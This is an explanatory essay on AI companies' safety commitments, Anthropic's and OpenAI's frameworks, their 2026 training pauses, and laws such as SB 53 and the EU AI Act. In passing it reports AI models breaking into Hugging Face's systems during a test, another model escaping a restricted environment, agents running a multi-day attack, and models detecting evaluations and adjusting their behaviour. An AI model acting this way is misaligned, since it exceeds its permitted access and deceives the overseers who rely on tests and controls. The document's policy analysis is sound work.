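AI companies have made nearly all their public safety promises since 2023. Some are joint promises to governments. Others are policies that a company writes for itself and can revise, as companies do with their climate targets.

### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, share what they learned about risks, and protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy. The other commitments covered rewards for people who report flaws, ways to identify AI-generated images and sound, public reports on what models can and cannot do, research on risks to society, and work on problems such as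 climate change. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Six companies signed further commitments at the White House in September 2026, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

The July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful than any then released, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* A signatory whose models never exceeded that level could therefore ignore much of the text without violating it.

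At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific promise to each publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework had to define the level of risk the company would consider intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

Anthropic had published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Its commitments were conditional. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft, and would pause if it could not introduce them in time. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's assessment for the research group GovAI.

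### What the White House scores measure

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to the 16 signatories. A company earned a point for each indicator if its own publications, up to the end of 2024, contained enough evidence that it had met the indicator. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent.

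The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, took the top six places. The scoring may partly explain this, because one indicator covers a forum or mechanism for sharing information.

The companies did worst on securing model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. The average implies that the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) together earned 8 of their 15 possible points.

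A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company may have scored low because it disclosed little, even if it acted. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Companies have good reason not to disclose how they guard their model weights, because the details could help a thief. Some signatories also mostly use other companies' models and have few weights of their own to guard. The 17 percent is therefore a poor measure of security, though it shows how little outsiders could check.

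High scores also need careful interpretation, because the researchers' automated search covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, six months before the first companies signed and 18 months before Apple did. Companies may have earned some points for practices that came before their promises. OpenAI's score is good evidence that it was doing most of what it had promised, but not that it did so because of the promise. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories report on their progress after six months, partly to show whether they are doing anything they would not have done otherwise.

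### Who met the Seoul deadline

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already published frameworks when they signed the Seoul commitments, so signing can't have caused those frameworks. Naver published one later in 2024. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft published theirs around the start of February 2025, just in time for the Paris summit, while xAI published only a draft.

The publication of so many frameworks in so few days suggests that the deadline affected at least their timing. But Zhipu, now called Z.ai, also signed in Seoul and still had no published framework in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, was also still urging Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full framework.

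### Anthropic's policy before 2026

Anthropic published nine versions of its safety policy between September 2023 and July 2026 and recorded the changes each time, which makes its framework the easiest to track and to criticise.

When Anthropic issued version 2.0 of its safety policy in October 2024, it admitted some lapses in the first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic (2026) still lists these lapses on its website and considers the risk from them minimal. It was more open about them than most companies were about missed climate targets. But it also responded by loosening the rules, extending the interval between tests from three months to six because, it argued, the old schedule had led to rushed work.

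In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level before it needed them. In May it narrowed its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. It argued that the few employees capable of such a theft did not significantly affect the risk. The argument may be right, but the timing invites suspicion, because Anthropic relaxed the standard just before putting ASL-3 into force that same month.

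The ASL-3 safeguards are nevertheless the best evidence that the policy changed what Anthropic did. They include classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says that it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with the policy, and that it applied safeguards when it could not tell whether a model had crossed the threshold. This is the company's own account, and Anthropic would have had reasons to block such requests without a policy, since a weapon made with its model's help would also be a disaster for the company.

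### What version 3.0 removed and added

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. The main change was to the commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) had described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and version 3.0 removed that language. The table lists the main changes, most of which Williams and Freund describe.

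| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied promise to pause if safeguards are inadequate | Promise removed, with duties to delay in two narrow situations |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Still required, whatever competitors do |
| Security against hackers working for states | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | First threshold at the work of an entry-level researcher | One much higher threshold |
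| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | Removed |
| Safety goals | No public roadmap | Public roadmap of non-binding goals |
| Overall risk | No regular report covering all models | Risk Report every three to six months |
| Outside review of risk | Some expert input | Required for the most capable models if the public report has significant redactions |

Anthropic removed the research threshold at a convenient time. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February, it had decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet do the work of an entry-level researcher, but said it was becoming increasingly difficult to be confident of this. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to make a formal case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. However, Anthropic had voluntarily published a report on much the same risk for Opus 4.6, and the new Risk Reports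 cover similar ground.

Anthropic gave several reasons for rewriting the policy. It argued that the total risk depends on every developer, so if careful companies paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also thought that some higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. It pointed to a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. It had also hoped that governments would act as models became more dangerous, but American politics had turned against regulation.

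The remaining reason is that an if-then promise depends on being able to tell when its condition has been met, and Anthropic found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, which was also ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. A developer in this position also has an incentive to say that a model hasn't crossed a threshold, because declaring that it has brings expensive duties.

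### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, according to the critical essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The essay's main criticism is that the company no longer commits to holding back potentially unsafe models if someone else releases one first.

In its defence, Anthropic says that it had always intended to revise the policy, and that a footnote already let it lower its safeguards if competitors didn't match them. But the 2023 version of the footnote applied only in an "extreme emergency", which weakens this defence. Anthropic broadened the footnote in 2024, while still calling the policy a public commitment on its first page. Williams and Freund conclude that the company gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct that impression.

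On the public evidence, Anthropic did not train a model that its old policy would have forbidden. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that the situation the company feared, in which it paused while less careful companies continued, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore withdrew its promise before keeping it required a pause. Similarly, a company that drops its 2030 emissions target in 2026 has not missed the target, but anyone who relied on it has still lost something. The people with most reason to feel misled were those who supported or joined Anthropic because they thought it had bound itself.

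Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's new policy at first but came to favour it, with reservations. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so they saw less loss in the change than other critics did, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. They especially like the Risk Reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. But they think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the extra openness, and that Anthropic still largely assesses its own work. They think whether the change turns out to be good depends on what Anthropic and its competitors do next.

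### Promises that depend on competitors

OpenAI has a similar clause, which The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) describes as letting the company lower its safety standards if a rival ships first. OpenAI added the clause in April 2025, on the conditions that it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, admit the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

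| Policy | Situation | What the company may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer close to causing a global catastrophe | May loosen its restrictions |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Competitor passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | May lower its safeguards, and would press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May adjust its requirements, and must say so |
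| Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model | Must delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Anthropic, 2026 | All competitors with such models have strong safeguards | Must match them, and delay if necessary |

The 2026 version changes what Anthropic must do when it doesn't know enough about its competitors. Under the 2024 version, it kept its strong safeguards unless it had a reason to lower them. Now it must delay only if it has good evidence that one of the two situations in the last rows applies, and it admits that it often won't have enough information to tell.

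A model is "highly capable" if it could automate the work of top research teams or dramatically accelerate it. Anthropic decides for itself whether a model has reached that level. Even if one has, no developer seems to have a clear lead at present, and there is little sign that every competitor has strong safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which would make a clear lead hard to establish.

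Conditional promises are attractive because a company can offer to do more if others do the same, without risking being the only one to act. But a single company's refusal can release all the others. Suppose four companies are building equally dangerous models, and three have promised to delay if all the others do. If the fourth refuses, none of the three has to delay, and each has kept its promise. In the industry clubs, by contrast, free riders benefited from work that other members still did.

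### The review behind the July 2026 headlines

In July 2026 *Here & Now*, an American public radio programme from WBUR and NPR, reported that leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols. Its report, *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), was based on the Future of Life Institute's summer index.

For the index, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, from public documents and a survey of the companies. It organised the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven experts then graded companies in each area from A to F, choosing for themselves how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+ overall, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat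 from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

These grades are expert opinions, and outsiders can't recalculate them because the institute keeps each expert's grades confidential. Most of the panel were academics, but one member, Sneha Revanur, leads a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Other experts might well have graded more generously.

The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached a danger limit. Some had made the pledge depend on competitors. This finding is more reliable than the institute's grades, because anyone can check it by comparing the companies' old and new policies. Only companies that had pledged to pause could weaken that pledge, which helps explain why the four include the three with the best overall grades.

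### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

A promise to pause is easy to keep when a company loses nothing by it, so the most informative cases are those in which a company gave something up. OpenAI did so in 2026. In July, some of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test of their hacking skills. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that on 7 August OpenAI said it was slowing development of a model called Astra because it "cannot rule out" hacking capabilities at the "critical" level, a danger threshold in OpenAI's own framework.

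OpenAI confirmed both reasons on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller runs continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*.

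The new safeguards also add to OpenAI's computing costs. The company introduced monitoring that should raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, and estimated that this uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. These figures come from *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected to release new models soon but said the slowdown would affect later ones.

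OpenAI appears to have kept an if-then promise. It had named the threshold in advance, and it acted when it could no longer be sure that the model was below it. But the company had also just had a serious security failure, which would have been a reason to stop and tighten its defences even without a framework, so nobody can say how much the framework influenced its decision.

Outsiders also had to rely on OpenAI's own account of the pause. Commenters quoted in the Yicai report asked what evidence would show that OpenAI had finished the safety work, and some suspected the pause was marketing. One suggested that safety could become an excuse for training runs that had gone badly. OpenAI paused training again in September after another model escaped a restricted environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). That makes the marketing theory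 less likely, since repeated escapes are bad publicity.

### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and the security of its weights. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety work. The models it already sells remain available.

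In an announcement quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. This removes the main difficulty with the OpenAI case. But he presented the delay as a new decision to hold the company to a higher standard, and did not say that the written policy required it. Anthropic may have wanted to delay even without the policy. The delay is therefore good evidence that the company will make some sacrifice for safety, but weaker evidence that a published promise can make it do so.

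Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. For a developer three months ahead of its nearest competitor, it would use up nearly half the lead. The benefit to the world could still be small, because other developers can continue their work and Anthropic's researchers may keep learning from smaller experiments.

The six-week delay could matter more than its length suggests if Anthropic uses the time to make its model weights much harder to steal. Outsiders will find this hard to judge because they can't see Anthropic's original schedule or most of its security.

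### What outside reviewers can add

Reviewers with access to a company's private evidence can answer some of these doubts. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the part of Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, that argued there was very little risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR (2026) later published an updated review that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make.

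Anthropic gave METR unpublished material, so METR could check more than the researchers who scored the White House commitments from public documents. METR's finding that the report's conclusion was poorly supported means that readers shouldn't rely on the report's reassurance alone. It doesn't mean that the risk was high, because the conclusion could still be true.

But access to private evidence can't make up for ambiguous tests, and METR has no power to stop a model. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally decide whether the safety case is good enough. Anthropic must hire outside reviewers only in certain cases, and it chooses them with the approval of a trust that helps oversee the company.

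Anthropic has also promised a roughly yearly outside check on whether it follows the policy, but the check covers procedures, not results. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme adopted a similar audit in 2005, and researchers found no effect on emissions. Reviews like METR's are more useful because they assess whether the risk is low.

However, openness can put a company at a disadvantage. When Williams and Freund wrote their assessment in early 2026, no other leading developer explained its decisions to proceed in the structured way that Anthropic does in its Risk Reports. Anthropic has therefore exposed itself to criticism that its competitors avoid by publishing less. FedEx and Kraft Heinz similarly exposed themselves to criticism when they admitted missing their climate targets.

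## Whether AI safety commitments are becoming law

Until 2025, no law specifically required AI companies to follow their safety frameworks. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and New York has passed a similar law. The European Union requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks. The US federal government has so far preferred another voluntary agreement.

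### What companies promised and what the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. Most leading developers signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A developer that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show compliance another way.

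| | Earlier promises | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Yes (Seoul, 2024) | Required | Required | Goes to the regulator, with a public summary where needed |
| Follow it | Yes | Required | Required | Signatories commit to it |
| Report serious incidents | Share information on risks, no deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
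| Outside assessment | Outside testing (White House, 2023) | Disclose whether outsiders took part | Much the same | Required by the code, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The incident-reporting rules add the most to companies' earlier promises, because they set a deadline and require companies to report to a government office. But much depends on what counts as an incident. Under SB 53, companies must report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or injury. A hacking attack that hurts nobody may therefore fall outside the rule, unless it meets another part of the definition, for example because the model deceived its developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. The Institute for Security and Technology's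 *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a discouraging precedent. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report.

The American laws require less outside assessment than the companies had promised. The White House signatories said in 2023 that outsiders would help test their models, but a company can comply with SB 53 by disclosing that no outsiders did. The stricter EU code requires independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified.

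The most important promise missing from these laws is the Seoul promise to hold back a model whose risks are too high. SB 53 does not ban the release of such a model. New York's legislature passed a ban in 2025 on releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed it and cut the maximum fines from $30 million to $3 million. None of these laws requires companies to keep their 2023 promises to research AI's risks to society and work on problems such as climate change.

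SB 53 also protects employees who report catastrophic risks, which the White House signatories had not promised to do. This may prove important because outsiders can check little of what happens inside these companies, as the scoring of the White House commitments showed.

### Making a company follow its own policy

SB 53 requires a company to follow a safety policy that the company writes and may rewrite, whereas the EU's emissions limits for new cars set the standard in law. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

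Suppose one company's framework rules out releasing a model that helps testers with a dangerous biology task in more than 1 percent of attempts. A competitor promises only to take test results into account. If both release models that help in 5 percent of attempts, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, although their models are equally dangerous. The first company would then have good reason to make its policy vaguer.

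SB 53 requires a company that changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore did not stop Anthropic when, in February 2026, it withdrew its promise to pause. But the rule makes it harder to drop a promise silently, as many companies did with their climate targets for 2020. The law also bans materially false statements, which makes it risky to pretend that an abandoned practice continues.

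The case for this design is that nobody yet knows where to set the limits. Anthropic found its own thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected, and a legislature would probably have done no better. A law that makes companies write down their methods and record the results could give lawmakers the evidence to set limits later. The EU has gone further. Signatories to its code define what level of risk they accept, but the European Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk and, as a last resort, have a model withdrawn from the market.

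Disclosure also works only if the tests are informative. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. A company could then follow its framework and publish its results honestly, and the public would still have a false picture of the model. Rost hypothesises that transparency helps less as models become more capable, but the paper compares only six systems of AI oversight.

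### Enforcement so far

The Midas Project alleged in September 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. In May, OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework, a document the law requires. Under the framework, the company assigns each new model a tier from one to three for each of four risks, including loss of control. According to Forlini, OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without giving tiers for any of them.

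OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. It had evaluated the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra "critical" for hacking. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that it ignored hacking risks, but a weaker one on loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older framework doesn't assess. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a model.

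The case also shows a way around this type of law. If a company keeps one policy for the regulator and another for its own decisions, the law may govern the less important one.

Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. If all three allegations were correct and each counted as one violation, OpenAI could pay at most $3 million. It was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding that month, so the fine would be at most 0.01 percent of that amount. The EU's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of $40 billion would be $1.2 billion. The European Commission has been able to impose such fines only since August 2026.

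California has since sued OpenAI, but mainly under older laws. The state had subpoenaed the company at the end of September, while monitoring whether the rest of the industry was complying with Californian law (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the lawsuit in San Francisco on 16 November (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). It concerns the July attack on Hugging Face and accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

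The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state alleges that hundreds of AI agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted the company. It also alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. That part of the case resembles the case against Snapchat. No court has ruled on these allegations.

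California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that private plaintiffs have sued OpenAI over the attack, and cite SB 53 to argue that the company can't escape blame by saying its models acted on their own.

### The White House accord and the blocked bill

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a short document that the White House called both the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and the "Accord on Super Intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four points. Each company should have:

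- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

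The promises to have an outside auditor and a board committee go further than SB 53. But none of the four points sets a level of risk at which a company must hold back a model. An auditor could confirm that a company's controls work as designed without judging whether the model is safe enough to release. Responsible Care's audits had the same weakness.

The White House announced no penalty for breaking the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Even without a new law, the FTC could treat it as deception if a company tells the public that an independent auditor checks its controls when none does. Duball writes in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the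 FTC was reportedly already investigating OpenAI and other developers when companies began to put the accord into practice.

On the same day, Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would require safety testing before companies release new AI models (Belmore 2026, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*). He asked for unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects, and Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, objected (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Cruz's record suggests he objected out of a general concern that heavy regulation would make America lose its lead. In 2025 he gave that reason for supporting a moratorium on state AI laws and for proposing to let AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules.

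### Whether the accord held off the bill

The coincidence looks like pre-emption by pledge, but the order of events makes this less likely.

| Date in September 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 | Senators from both parties disagree over how far a safety bill should go |
| 15 | Two other senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, press for a vote on their own AI bill |
| 24 | Warner plans to ask the Senate to pass the testing bill |
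| 29, early morning | Talks on a joint bill have stalled |
| 29, later | Six companies sign the accord, and Cruz blocks Warner's bill |

*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) is the source for the first event, and Belmore is the source for the third. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes the pressure for a vote. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), published hours before the White House meeting, reported that talks had already stalled, so the signing can't have caused the deadlock. However, senators may have known that an accord was coming, and a party whose president prefers voluntary promises has less reason to compromise on a law.

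Cruz's objection is also weak evidence of the Senate's overall view, because a single senator can block a request for unanimous consent. Most bills that senators bring up this way without prior agreement would fail regardless of timing.

The evidence for pre-emption would be stronger if senators who had supported a testing bill in mid-September withdrew their support in October and cited the accord, or if White House messages showed that officials chose the accord's date or terms to weaken the Senate talks. A researcher could also compare bills on the accord's subject with bills on AI matters it doesn't cover, such as chatbots for children. The accord would be the most likely explanation if only the first group lost sponsors after 29 September, but the approaching election would be a better one if both groups did.

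It is also possible that the threat of a law produced the accord, as the bargaining model would predict. Drafts showing that companies accepted outside audits only after the Senate talks began would support this. But the summer's hacking incidents gave both senators and companies a reason to act, so they could have led to both the accord and the bill without either affecting the other.

At least in public, some signatories were not trying to avoid legislation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. So if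 the accord delays a law, the White House may be more responsible than the companies.

### Developers who ask for binding rules

In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a federal law that would require developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

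The best argument for making AI safety commitments law is that the law would bind competitors too, so a careful company could slow down without falling behind them. But it couldn't bind a Chinese developer's work in China.

Sceptics can reply that a company risks little by asking for a law when the president opposes one. Support for a particular bill is better evidence that the company wants regulation. OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require developers to take in outside evaluators (Rubio-Licht, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, 2026). The bill would let the commerce secretary restrict a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, and would set penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Three violations lasting 30 days could cost $900 million, compared with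 $3 million for three violations of SB 53.

But OpenAI would also benefit from the bill. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it would override new state laws on outside audits and incident reporting. A Senate draft described by Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, would likewise combine a power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws. A company might accept a strict federal rule to avoid fifty state ones. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, argues that states should keep their full authority until Congress has put a strong federal law into effect.

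A federal law could also be weak in practice. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the bill sets up a new office and gives it 180 days to write its rules, but does not authorise a budget or give it power to hire. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises another proposal, which would require a federal agency to evaluate every frontier model before release. The agency could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline because it was understaffed, developers could go ahead anyway.

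### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge deserves to be taken seriously, because the leading developers have the staff to deal with evaluators and risk assessments, and they would supply much of the expertise for writing the rules. A new competitor would face the same paperwork with far less revenue. Politicians who fear a catastrophe may also misjudge which rules are necessary.

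Parts of the plan don't fit the charge of regulatory capture well. The waiting period would most hurt whichever company had the strongest model, and 90 days could use up its whole lead. Lawmakers can also exempt small developers, as California did with its revenue threshold. An exemption protects competition but leaves a gap if a small company builds a dangerous model, so lawmakers have to decide how much of each risk to accept. A useful test of capture is whether the companies asking for the law still support it when someone else drafts the terms.

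### An industry standards body

Rubio-Licht reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed setting up a body to test advanced models before release. The idea came from a July 2026 essay by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers. Such a body could hire people who understand the models, pay them well, and change its tests within weeks. Musk has suggested a simpler arrangement in which competitors test each other's models.

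Federal law, however, requires most brokers to belong to FINRA, and a government agency oversees it, so a broker that FINRA expels loses its business. An AI developer that quit a voluntary body would lose only some reputation, as X did when it left the EU's disinformation code. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other measures, such as a requirement that companies fix the faults testers find. The proposal is therefore strongest alongside a law that makes membership compulsory.

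### Whether a fast-moving field needs voluntary rules

People who prefer voluntary rules argue that any statute will soon be out of date. Even defining which models a statute covers is hard. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, distinguishes models at the current cutting edge, which change as the field advances, from models above a fixed level of risk. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations is easy to check, but developers may learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had made the AI principles and legislative ideas in an earlier House report obsolete.

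A company's freedom to rewrite its framework in a week helps the public only if the changes improve safety, and four leading developers used that freedom to weaken promises to pause. Lawmakers can also allow for updates by setting the duty in law and leaving the details to someone who can change them. SB 53 leaves the details to the company, and the EU leaves many of them to a code that officials can revise.

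Voluntary rules can also serve as a trial for later laws, as Liu (2026) hopes in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*. The paper notes that even an administration that had promised to reduce AI oversight created a federal review framework for frontier models in June 2026. Europe benefited from waiting to regulate phone chargers, and the delay did little harm beyond leaving people with extra cables. If developers are right about the dangers they describe, waiting for the best rule could do far more harm in AI, and passing a law that needs amending every two years may be the smaller mistake.
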